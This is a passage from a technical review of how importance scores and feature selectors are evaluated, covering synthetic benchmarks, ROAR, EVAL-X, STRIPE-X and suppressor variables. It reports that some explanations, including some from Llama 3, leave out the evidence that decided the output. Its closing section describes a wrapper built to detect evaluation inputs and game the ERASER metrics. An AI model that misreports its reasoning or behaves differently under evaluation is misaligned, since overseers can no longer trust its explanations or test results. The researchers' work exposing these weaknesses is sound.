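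When the class-specific methods explained the predicted class instead, the results were less clear. Averaged over different numbers of revealed features, the best log-probability came from REAL-X on the heart recordings and from FastSHAP-KL on the retinal photographs, but from LIME and a version of SHAP on the discharge notes. Class-specific scores also have legitimate uses. For example, a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule help stop bacteria from growing can ask for the evidence in favour of that outcome for every molecule. Because the class is always the same, the choice of class can't reveal which molecules work.

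## Testing scores where the right answer is known

The judge model estimates how much evidence a selection contains, but it can't identify which features the selector should have shown. Researchers who generate data from a rule they chose know which features determine the label, so they can compare any network's scores with those features.

### Three datasets with a control-flow feature

Jethani and colleagues used three synthetic datasets called S1, S2 and S3, from a family on which the developers of L2X and INVASE had also tested their selectors. Each input has eleven features, which are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + f(x)), where f is one of three functions:

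f_A = exp(x₁x₂)

f_B = exp(x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4)

f_C = exp(−10 sin(0.2x₇) + |x₈| + x₉ + exp(−x₁₀) − 2.4)

The sign of x₁₁ determines which function applies. S1 uses f_A when x₁₁ is negative and f_B otherwise. S2 does the same with f_A and f_C, and S3 with f_B and f_C.

Consider a row of S1 where x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and the squares of x₃ to x₆ add up to 2. If x₁₁ is −1, then f = e² and the label is 1 with probability 0.12. If x₁₁ is 1, then f = e⁻² and the probability is 0.88. No formula contains x₁₁, but it is always relevant because its sign determines which formula applies. The other relevant features are x₁ and x₂ when x₁₁ is negative, and x₃ to x₆ when it isn't.

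Jethani and colleagues report three rates. The true positive rate is the share of relevant features that the selector picks. The false discovery rate is the share of picked features that are irrelevant. The control-flow selection rate is the share of inputs for which the selector picks x₁₁.

The last rate is needed because the other two don't always reveal a serious fault. Suppose a selector for S1 always selects the inputs of the right function but never x₁₁. It finds two of three relevant features when x₁₁ is negative and four of five otherwise, so its true positive rate averages about 73% and its false discovery rate is zero. A cautious selector that sometimes misses a feature could have the same two rates, but this one misses x₁₁, the decisive feature, every time.

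In each cell of the table, the three figures are for S1, S2 and S3.

| | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-flow selection rate, % | 100 / 100 / 100 | 24.3 / 31.2 / 61.5 | 41.1 / 47.2 / 37.6 | 35.0 / 24.5 / 27.2 |
| True positive rate, % | 98.4 / 96.7 / 93.5 | 78.5 / 81.1 / 81.0 | 80.6 / 80.4 / 86.3 | 84.7 / 75.6 / 83.5 |
| False discovery rate, % | 10.7 / 6.3 / 2.6 | 22.0 / 20.2 / 19.0 | 1.3 / 3.1 / 1.1 | 1.3 / 1.6 / 1.1 |
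| AUROC, own predictor | 0.782 / 0.805 / 0.875 | 0.752 / 0.790 / 0.852 | 0.803 / 0.806 / 0.886 | 0.799 / 0.805 / 0.886 |
| AUROC, judge model | 0.774 / 0.804 / 0.873 | 0.742 / 0.771 / 0.848 | 0.740 / 0.783 / 0.868 | 0.762 / 0.773 / 0.867 |

On S1, INVASE predicted the label better than REAL-X, with an AUROC of 0.803 against 0.782. But INVASE showed x₁₁, the deciding feature, for only 41.1% of inputs, while REAL-X showed it for all of them. Choosing the method with the better predictions would therefore mean choosing the one that usually hides the deciding feature. Under the judge, REAL-X scored higher, with 0.774 against 0.740 for INVASE.

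In theory, a jointly trained selector should never select x₁₁. Jethani and colleagues attribute the exceptions to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X's fixed budget, which left room for extra features. The fixed budget also explains L2X's many false discoveries. On S1, it always selected four features, one more than were relevant when x₁₁ was negative. On S3, the budget of five equals the number of relevant features, so L2X selected an irrelevant feature for each relevant one it missed, and both error rates are 19%.

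Oddly, BASE-X seems to have selected x₁₁ on S1 when that feature was negative and left it out otherwise. Finding every relevant feature except x₁₁ would give a true positive rate of 73%. The feature x₁₁ makes up a third of the relevant features when it is negative and a fifth otherwise. If BASE-X's published rate of 84.7% is an average over inputs, at least nine in ten of its selections of x₁₁ must have come when x₁₁ was negative.

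REAL-X has the highest false discovery rate apart from L2X. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to training the predictor on random masks, but the penalty probably contributed too. They chose each method's λ for the best accuracy, which on S1 gave 0.05 for REAL-X, 0.15 for BASE-X and 0.2 for INVASE. With a low penalty, a method selects more irrelevant features. A low penalty also makes REAL-X more likely to keep a control-flow feature, as the three-bit example showed, so its 100% rate may not hold at higher penalties.

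### When the network learned something else

All three rates compare the selected features with the rule behind the data. If the network has learned a different rule, a faithful explanation of the network scores poorly.

The list of relevant features can even be wrong about the data for particular inputs. In S1, when x₁ is 0 and x₁₁ is negative, both labels are equally likely whatever x₂ is, but a selector that hides x₂ still loses a point.

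Researchers have studied this problem most closely in graph neural networks, which take a graph of connected nodes as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A common benchmark attaches a small motif, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, to each random graph. The motif determines the label, so the explanation should be the motif. Faber and colleagues criticized such benchmarks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes their objections.

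One objection to these tests is that a network can treat a class as the default. If every graph contains either motif A or motif B, the network can detect B and predict A whenever B is absent. An explainer that doesn't highlight motif A is then right about the network. Part of a motif may also be enough to identify it, so a faithful explanation may highlight only that part. And if the network never learned the task well, its mistakes count against the explainer.

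Some trained networks do use a default class. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph network that can be converted into decision trees and read. On a benchmark where the motif is either a house or a cycle, the network had learned to recognize only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations for graphs with cycles therefore missed the planted motif.

Testing against a planted answer can also give an explainer too high a score. Nodes close to the one being classified often belong to the planted motif, so a rule that picks them scores well without using the neural network. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* cites experiments by Amara and colleagues in which such simple baselines almost always beat the purpose-built explainers on the early benchmarks.

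Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, trained a network on deliberately biased data. Certain motifs tended to occur with certain kinds of background graph, so the network could use the background as a shortcut. PGExplainer, an explainer that is itself a trained network, gave much the same explanations for this network as for one trained on clean data, and both sets of explanations matched the motifs. A benchmark that compared explanations with the motifs would have given PGExplainer a high score even though it missed the bias.

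High accuracy doesn't show what a network has learned. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) placed relevant objects in the centre and at the edge of images. They trained a network to 100% accuracy on the training images and found that it used only the objects at the edge.

Tabular data has the same problem. Covaci and colleagues tested their gates on data they generated from a weighted sum, with weights running from 0.5 for feature 5 down to 0.05 for feature 4. A network that ignored feature 4 and assumed its average value would still classify about 98% of cases correctly, which is the accuracy they report for the 16-feature version. Their correct order ranks feature 4 above all the noise features, but the accuracy doesn't show that the network used feature 4.

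The confusion can also distort a comparison between methods. Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024), in *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, generated tables with known informative and noise columns. The attention weights in their network separated the two kinds of column better than SHAP did. But SHAP was applied to a different model, based on decision trees, whose accuracy fell faster as the classes became harder to tell apart. Raieli and colleagues note that the SHAP scores followed the tree model's accuracy, so SHAP may have correctly described a worse model.

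The planted answer stays the same when a network is retrained, but the network's scores may change. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) reports that graph networks that output their own explanations give inconsistent ones when trained from different random seeds. The paper attributes this to weak limits on the explanation's size, which allow redundant parts, and finds that combining several networks reduces the effects of this redundancy. A single successful run on planted data is therefore weak evidence for a training method.

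*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse failure in such networks, many of which can have the lowest possible error on the task while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label. A test with planted features would expose this only if the unrelated explanation also happened to miss those features.

### Checking what the network uses

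The most direct remedy is to change one planted feature in the test data, keep the others fixed and see whether the output changes. S1 suits this test because its features are independent and x₁₁ is as likely to be negative as positive, so a row with the sign of x₁₁ reversed is as typical of the data as the original. In the row described earlier, reversing the sign should move the prediction from about 0.12 to about 0.88. If the prediction doesn't change, the network hasn't learned the rule, and its scores shouldn't be judged by that rule.

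With a selector, the effect of changing a feature depends on whether the selector sees the change. INVASE's predictor can't respond to x₁₁ directly if the selector has hidden it. But the selector reads the whole row, so reversing the sign of x₁₁ can change which features it selects and therefore the prediction. If this happens while x₁₁ stays hidden, the explanation has left out something the whole system uses, and it can no longer be defended by the objection about data and model. Plunkett and colleagues solved a similar problem with language models by comparing the models' reports with the weights the models actually used, not the weights the researchers had tried to instil.

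Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, plant a feature that a network must use to be accurate. In their example, a watermark is correlated with cancer in a set of X-rays, but a network could still diagnose cancer from the tissue alone. So they first reassign the labels, keeping each one with probability r and flipping it otherwise, and then add watermarks to match the new labels. A network that doesn't use the watermark can't average more than max(r, 1 − r) accuracy. At r = 0.5 the original image doesn't help predict the new label, so any network with 95% accuracy must rely on the watermark.

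A network might rely on the absence of a watermark. If only the positive images have one, the network can classify an image as negative because its corner is empty. A correct score map for that image then highlights the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any of the changes could have altered as correct, even in images that were not altered there.

They applied the method to photographs of easily confused bird species, altering parts of the images with blur, noise, a watermark, or shifts in colour or brightness. Of 100 networks, 70 were right on more than 95% of the test images. None of the five post hoc methods consistently put nearly all its score on the altered region. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put an average of 69% of its score there, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often detected the presence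 of a watermark better than its absence.

The same procedure works for networks that output their own scores, because it changes only the data. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with attention learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy. It had to use these words to do so, but they received 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the text.

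Selectors did much better on these reviews. Zhou and colleagues tested the design by Lei and colleagues and a later one with softened masks, at several limits on the share of words shown. The selections were close to the best possible, except those of the softened selector at its lowest limit, which tended to pick the first few words of a review.

In a harder version, the articles in one half of the review matched the label and those in the other half were random. Both selectors chose almost only articles, but they often picked some from the uninformative half and missed informative ones. The problem was worse for the selector trained with a score-function gradient. The predictor doesn't necessarily use every word it is shown, so a reader of these rationales would credit words that had no influence.

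Zhang and colleagues removed the uncertainty about training by not training at all. They set the weights of an image classifier by hand so that it counts the pixels of each colour and names the most common one. To detect a red value of exactly R, the network combines simple units:

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

I_R(x) = ReLU( I_{>R−1}(x) − I_{>R}(x) )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole numbers, I_{>i} is 1 if x exceeds i and 0 otherwise, so I_R is 1 only when x equals R. A pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b then passes through

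C = ReLU( I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2 )

which is 1 if all three values match and 0 if any of them doesn't. Later layers add up the matches. The finished network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so it resembles an ordinary image classifier in size, but every pixel of a listed colour has a known and equal effect on that colour's count. One of the methods tested, DeepSHAP, highlighted the right patches but gave some pixels positive scores and others negative ones, even when they had similar colours and lay close together.

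Passing such a test shows only that the method works on that network, though a failure is informative. Hand-set weights also suit only some designs. Explainers such as CXPlain and FastSHAP are trained to explain a finished model, so one could train them on the colour counter and check their output pixel by pixel. But a selector and its predictor learn together, so setting the predictor by hand would remove the part of the training that causes encoding. Reassigned labels and interventions are better tests for these designs.

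### Planted objects in photographs

Earlier image benchmarks tested only whether the right one of two scores was higher, not whether either score was exactly correct. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) combined a dataset with models trained so that the relative importance of features was known in advance. It compares scores between pairs of models and between pairs of inputs. Some widely used methods gave high scores to features that should have mattered less.

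Zhou and colleagues doubt that the true importance was known. The benchmark includes models that classify the background of an image when the object in front is also correlated with the label, and the object is supposed to get a high score. But the background is enough for perfect accuracy, so a model could ignore the object. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to a dataset by Adebayo and colleagues in which dogs and birds each have their own background. Adebayo and colleagues had found that a model could classify the images from the background alone and concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was also accurate with the animals alone.

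Relative comparisons of scores need weaker assumptions than listing every correct pixel, but they still need an intervention on the trained model to confirm that the planted object affects its output.

### Suppressor variables

Even complete knowledge of the data and the model may leave the right answer in dispute. Suppose y is the weight of the jam in a jar, x₁ is the weight of the full jar and x₂ is the weight of the empty jar, all measured as differences from their averages. Writing z for the jam and d for the glass gives

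x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d, y = z

Let z and d be independent, each with variance 1. The empty jar's weight is uncorrelated with the jam's, so x₂ alone is useless for predicting y. The full jar's weight has variance 2 and a covariance of 1 with y, so x₁ alone explains 1²/(2 · 1) = 50% of the variance in y. With both features, subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives z, which predicts y perfectly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

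How important is x₂? Measured by explained variance, the definitions of importance give different answers:

| Definition | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss when removed from the pair | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that a suppressor should score zero. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature as important if it is statistically associated with the target, and presents a linear benchmark on which many popular methods do poorly because they assign importance to suppressors. The paper acknowledges that commonly used criteria count suppressors as important.

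One of their reasons is that a scientist who sees a high score may take the feature for a sign of the disease when the two are unrelated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that a high score for a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, may look like discrimination, although the model may only be removing the attribute's influence from other features. For example, if a test is biased against one group, a model could use group membership to correct the test scores.

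*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) explains why the methods behave this way. Because x₁ depends on both y and x₂, learning x₂ tells us something about y once we know x₁. A full jar that weighs more than average suggests more jam, unless the glass turns out to be heavy. Models use this dependence to improve their predictions. The same paper warns that a score doesn't show whether a feature is a suppressor or a confounder, a variable that influences both the target and another feature, and that confusing the two can lead to wrong conclusions about the model.

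Other definitions give the opposite answer. Jethani and colleagues look for the smallest set of features that gives the same label distribution as the full input. In the jam example, only x₁ and x₂ together meet this condition, so a selector that shows both is correct under their definition but makes a false discovery under the other one. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ also responds to x₂ as strongly as to x₁, but in the opposite direction.

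The association standard also misses important features in S1. When x₁₁ is negative, the label depends on the product x₁x₂. If we know only x₁, positive and negative values of x₂ are equally likely and their effects cancel, so the label is 1 with probability ½ whatever x₁ is. When x₁₁ isn't negative, x₁ has no effect. The same is true of x₂, so neither feature is associated with the label on its own. The standard would therefore classify both as unimportant, even though they alone determine the label's probability when x₁₁ is negative, which is the case for half the inputs.

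If the aim is to explain a model, the case for counting x₂ as important is stronger, because deleting it would ruin half the prediction. The warning about protected attributes is sound, but it concerns what readers infer from a score, because the corrected test does depend on group membership. If the aim is to find which measurements are related to a disease, association is the safer standard. Anyone designing a benchmark with suppressors has to choose one of these aims before marking any score as wrong.

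### Experts as the reference

Real data rarely comes with a known rule, so researchers often ask experts what the answer should be. Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank the parts of chest X-rays that four methods had selected. The radiologists saw the selections in random order and could declare ties. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

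REAL-X's average rank of 1.08 means it came first or tied for first almost every time. Its selections followed the edges of the heart, where doctors look because they diagnose the condition by comparing the heart's width with the chest's. Ranking selections by whether they are enough for a diagnosis favours methods that show a large part of the image, and L2X was limited to ten blocks of pixels.

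The rankings below first place are harder to interpret. The radiologists clearly preferred BASE-X to L2X, but the judge model was about equally accurate with both, at 51.7% for BASE-X and 54.0% for L2X. That is a difference of seven of the 300 test images, in L2X's favor. BASE-X's selections may look more sensible without containing more evidence, or the judge may be unable to extract evidence that a radiologist can see.

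Neither explanation is about what the predictor used. The radiologists judged plausibility, so they would have ranked a faithful selection last if the network had relied on a hospital's watermark. Zhou and colleagues make the same complaint about the SmoothGrad method, whose developers presented its cleaner maps as an improvement although nobody had shown that a correct map should be smooth.

Experts can instead test whether explanations help them do their work, which doesn't require them to supply the right answer. The results depend heavily on the study's design. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes a study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model's predictions and explanations than without them. The study didn't test the predictions alone, so they may account for all of the improvement. The same paper compares two studies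 of card fraud detection that recruited the same group of experts. In one, a model with explanations did better than a model without them. In the other, after a slight change to the set-up, the researchers found no significant difference.

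## Testing scores by hiding features

Most real datasets have no planted features to check against, and experts can judge only whether an explanation looks sensible, so researchers usually test importance scores by hiding features. If the scores are right, hiding the top-scoring features should make the prediction worse, and showing only those features should barely change it.

### Hiding features from the original model

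The simplest test uses the trained model as it is. For text, many papers report two measures from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. Sufficiency is its confidence given only the highlighted words minus its confidence given the full text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is 70% sure a short film review is positive, but 40% sure without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3. If the model were 65% sure given only the highlighted words, sufficiency would be −0.05. For images, researchers usually hide pixels in order of importance and record the model's accuracy at each step.

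But a model trained on complete inputs may behave strangely on incomplete ones. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, the accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

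If a set of scores does well in a test on the original model, the test can't show whether this is because the highlighted pixels matter or because hiding them leaves holes that disrupt the network's predictions.

### Retraining after hiding

Hooker and colleagues therefore retrain the network. In their test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), they score every pixel in the training and test images, replace the top-scoring share of pixels in each image with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the scores. They trained five networks for each combination of five shares between 10% and 90%, 18 ways of scoring pixels and three collections of photographs, for a total of 1,350 networks.

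The basic gradient-based methods tested did no better than random scores. Two methods did much better. Both compute a gradient map for each of many noisy copies of the image; one then averages the squared maps, and the other takes the variance of the maps. Averaging the maps without squaring them gave worse results than a single map.

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it replaces the model that needed explaining. If a model reads only the first of two identical columns, a retrained network can switch to the second when the first is hidden, so a correct score for the first column looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone. They suggest hiding features in several steps and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

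Their check on artificial data shows how much retraining affects the result. They used 16 features, four of them informative, and ranked all 16 in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they hid these 12, which made a terrible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they started to hide the informative features. They conclude that ROAR is the better test.

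The formula that generated the data suggests a different interpretation. All 16 features share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel the noise in the other four. These 12 are suppressor variables, like the empty jar in the jam example. Hiding them worsens the original model's predictions because it relied on them, while a retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. The older test correctly shows that the original model used the 12 features, and ROAR correctly shows that a model can predict the label without them.

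### Codes and shapes in the masks

A retrained network can also learn from the masks. Suppose the scores correctly highlight the strokes of each handwritten digit. Hiding the strokes leaves a hole in the same shape, and a new network can learn to identify the digit from the hole. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives these scores a poor result.

Retraining on only the highlighted features leads to the opposite mistake. L2X's single pixels, whose positions encoded the digit, would get an excellent result, because a new network could learn the code just as L2X's own predictor did. Jethani and colleagues reject retraining for this reason and because every new explanation method needs its own set of networks.

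ROAR also misses control-flow encoding. In the three-bit example, the label y usually matches a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. Suppose a selection shows only the deciding bit. Hiding that bit leaves c and the irrelevant bit, which together predict y no better than chance. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR therefore gives this selection the best possible score, even though it conceals c. Always selecting a avoids this encoding but gets a worse score, because b and c remain visible and still predict y whenever c = 0.

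The shape of the hidden area matters too. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) hid half of each image in a set of photographs of 200 bird species, either as scattered random pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with the scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle. With 90% hidden, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neither way of hiding pixels uses any information about a model, but under ROAR the rectangle looks like a far better explanation.

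Song and colleagues then blurred the score maps from several methods, which makes the hidden areas more compact. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another filter, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby, improved it in 74. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, neither filter can add information about the model, because both use only the score map. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce such distortions.

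Blurring could improve a noisy map without adding information, just as averaging several measurements of a length gives a better estimate than any one of them. The blurring result may therefore not reflect a bias. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of one because they don't depend on the model. For a compact map, random areas of similar shape are a better ROAR baseline than scattered random pixels, which are too easy to beat.

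### What FRESH guarantees

FRESH also trains a new network on altered inputs, but it keeps the highlighted words and deletes the others. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, designed it as a way to build text classifiers that show their evidence. It has three stages:

1. A network learns the task from full texts, and a scoring method such as attention rates how important each word was to it.
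2. An extractor keeps the top-scoring words or the best unbroken passage. It can apply a cut-off to the scores directly or be a network trained to imitate the result.
3. A separate classifier trains on the extracts and makes the final predictions from extracts alone.

(Puli and colleagues use the name FRESH differently, for a test that deletes the highlighted words and predicts the label from the remaining ones. That test is closer to ROAR.)

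Jain and colleagues call the extracts faithful by construction, because the classifier receives no other words. This holds even if the first-stage scores are not faithful. Training the stages separately also avoids the noisy gradients of a jointly trained selector, and Jain and colleagues report that it predicts better than joint training.

However, the guarantee covers only the last stage. The first network reads the whole text, so a word that never reaches the classifier can still affect the prediction by changing which words do. In the three-bit example, an extract might contain only the deciding bit. Deletion removes all trace of its position, but the bit matches y 90% of the time whether it is a or b, so the classifier predicts as well as if it had also received c. High accuracy on the extracts is therefore no evidence against encoding.

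### One judge and the inclusion curve

The judge model, EVAL-X, is trained on inputs with randomly hidden features, so it can handle incomplete inputs and doesn't learn to decode labels from the pattern of hidden features. The same judge can test any number of methods.

For methods that rank features instead of selecting a fixed set, Jethani and colleagues use an inclusion curve. They show the judge the top n% of each input's features, record the average log-probability of the correct label over the test set, and repeat this as n goes from 0 to 100. The area under the curve is the average height:

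iAUC = E_n E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ log p_judge(y | top n% of x) ]

where n is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. A higher area means that the top-ranked features predict the label better on average.

The table applies this to three rankings of the three-bit example, assuming a perfect judge. All log-probabilities in this section are natural logarithms, measured in nats.

| Ranking | One feature | Two features | Three features | Area |
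|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, deciding bit, other bit | −0.69 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.45 |
| Deciding bit, c, other bit | −0.44 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| a, c, b for every input | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.33 | −0.48 |

The second ranking has the largest area, although its one-feature explanation is the one that encodes. Its two-feature explanation includes c and no longer encodes. This difference is not visible from the area alone, so it is better to report the whole curve, especially if users will see only a few features.

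Jethani and colleagues also show that if the ranking method isn't given the true label and the judge is perfect, the ranking with the largest area is the one that keeps the probabilities of all the classes as close as possible to their values given the full input, averaged over all values of n. A ranking based only on evidence for the predicted class is therefore not optimal in general.

A judge trained on the correct labels tests explanations of the data, which Puli and colleagues distinguish from explanations of a model. To test explanations of a model, one can train the judge on labels drawn from the model's predictions. Like FastSHAP's surrogate, this judge can still give credit to a column that the model never uses.

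### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for a test. A test weakly detects encoding if the selections with the best possible score never encode. It strongly detects encoding if every selection that doesn't encode scores higher than every selection that does.

ROAR fails the weak standard because it gives its best score to the deciding bit alone. EVAL-X meets the standard if the judge's probabilities are correct. It gives its best score only when the revealed values always give the same label probabilities as the whole input, so the choice of features can't add any information about the label.

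EVAL-X fails the strong standard. In the three-bit example, the best score of −0.33 requires showing both c and the deciding bit, so no selection limited to one feature can reach it. Always showing c scores −0.69, and always showing a scores −0.61. The encoding selection, which shows only the deciding bit, scores 0.9 · ln 0.7 + 0.1 · ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44, because the judge gives a probability of 0.7 to the answer that is right 90% of the time. EVAL-X therefore scores the encoding selection higher than the two that don't encode.

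The strong standard ranks always showing an irrelevant feature above an informative selection that rarely uses encoding. That makes sense for someone who wants to rule out encoding before comparing anything else, but it is a poor definition of a useful explanation.

### STRIPE-X

To meet the strong standard, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty measures how much a selection encodes. With x_S for the revealed values and E_S for whether the selector chose exactly those features, as in their definition of encoding, the new score is

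STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ, with φ = E[ I(E_S; y | x_S) ]

Here I is mutual information, the average is over the explanations the selector produces, and α is a multiplier the tester chooses. The term φ is zero exactly when the selection doesn't encode.

For the selection that shows only the deciding bit, suppose a = 1. Before we know the label, the chance that the selector chose a is 0.5, since that depends on c. If we learn that y = 1, the chance rises to 0.45/0.7 ≈ 0.64. If we learn that y = 0, it falls to 0.05/0.3 ≈ 0.17. The mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new chance and the old one. The divergences are 0.041 and 0.243, and y is 1 with probability 0.7, so

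φ = 0.7 · 0.041 + 0.3 · 0.243 ≈ 0.10

The other cases give the same number by symmetry. With α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues use, the score becomes −0.44 − 20 · 0.10 ≈ −2.5.

| Selection | Log-probability from the features left over (ROAR, lower is better) | EVAL-X | φ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the deciding bit | −0.69 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the deciding bit | −0.69 | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.5 |
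| Always a | −0.51 | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.51 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The proof that a large enough multiplier works has two steps. The penalty is zero for a selection that doesn't encode. Its revealed values contain all the information the explanation gives about the label, so its EVAL-X score can't be lower than the score from guessing with the overall frequency of each label. That minimum is −H(y), where H(y) is the entropy of the label, its average uncertainty in nats. It equals −0.69 for two equally common labels.

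For a selection that encodes, EVAL-X can't exceed −H(y|x), the score of the full input. STRIPE-X is therefore at most −H(y|x) − αφ, which drops below the floor once

α > [ H(y) − H(y|x) ] / φ

In the example, the right side is (0.693 − 0.325)/0.102 ≈ 3.6. But a multiplier of 2.5 is roughly enough, because the encoding selection starts at −0.44 rather than −0.33.

If the estimates are accurate, a score below the floor of −H(y) proves that a selection encodes, whatever the multiplier. A higher score doesn't show whether the selection encodes, because the multiplier may be too small.

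### Dogs, cats and film reviews

Puli and colleagues tried the three tests on the images where a colour patch determines which of two animal pictures supplies the label. They built two honest explanations and three that encode. Of these three, the position code shows one of two colour patches depending on the predicted label. The prediction-based explanation shows the patch that best agrees with the prediction from the whole image, and the control-flow one shows the picture that supplies the label but not the colour patch. Higher is better in every column, and the ROAR figure is the prediction error after hiding the explanation.

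| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and deciding picture | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower picture | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position code | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Control-flow | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the three encoding explanations the same score as the best non-encoding one. EVAL-X ranks the best non-encoding explanation first, but it ranks the same two encoding explanations above the other non-encoding one, which always shows the lower picture. Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones, and only encoding explanations score below the floor of −0.69. STRIPE-X also detected encoding in REAL-X when Puli and colleagues limited that method to one patch.

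They then scored Llama 3's explanations for film reviews. Most left out the sentence that decided which adjective described the film. The EVAL-X score was −0.497, which seems good compared with a floor of −0.69. But φ was 0.114, so the STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

This result depends little on the multiplier, since any value above about 1.7 would have put the score below the floor. But it does depend on which reviews Puli and colleagues counted. They generated 10,000 but kept only the 8,136 where Llama 3 had made one of its five most common selections, because φ is hard to estimate for rare ones. The score therefore doesn't cover Llama 3's less common selections.

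### When the estimates are wrong

On real data, the tester can only estimate the true STRIPE-X score, using two networks. The judge estimates the label's probabilities, and a second network estimates how likely the selector was to choose a set of features, with and without knowledge of the label. Errors in either network can change the test's result.

In the noise-feature case, a badly trained judge gives irrelevant inputs a perfect score, which shows the danger for EVAL-X. The dog-and-cat table shows the same danger for φ. Dividing the penalty by 20 gives an estimated φ of about 0.023 for the control-flow explanation. If a network could recognise the animals perfectly, seeing a dog in one picture would make the label "dog" 75% likely, and also knowing that this picture determines the label would make it certain. φ would then be about 0.22, more than nine times the estimate. With a multiplier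 of 10 instead of 20, the control-flow explanation would have scored −0.64 and would not have looked suspicious.

A larger multiplier would catch more cases, but it would also magnify errors in the estimate of φ. The best honest explanation in the table has a true φ of zero, and its estimated φ of about 0.002 lowered its score by 0.04. If the estimate had been wrong by 0.02, the penalty would have been 0.4, and the score would have fallen below the floor.

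Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated the known encoding explanations from the known non-encoding ones in all their experiments. The number does not come from the theory. A tester with new data can check it the same way, by building a position code and a constant selection and seeing whether the score separates them.

The proof has a related gap. It shows that for any pair of encoding and non-encoding selections, some multiplier α gives the non-encoding one the higher score, but the multiplier can differ from pair to pair. For example, a selector could show c and the deciding bit for almost every input but leave out c for one input in a thousand, picked by an irrelevant feature. This selector encodes, but its φ is less than a millionth. With α = 20, its score is still about −0.33, far above the score for always showing c. So a fixed multiplier doesn't give strong detection in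 general. The encoding selections missed for this reason encode very little, so the gap is less serious in practice than the errors in estimating φ.

### Training on the test

A test can lose its value once someone trains a model or an explanation to do well on it. Hsia and colleagues showed this for the ERASER measures without changing any explanations. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that detects whether its input is a full text, only the highlighted words, or a text with the highlighted words missing. The program returns the classifier's normal prediction for full texts, complete confidence in the label for highlighted words alone, and zero confidence in it for texts with those words missing.

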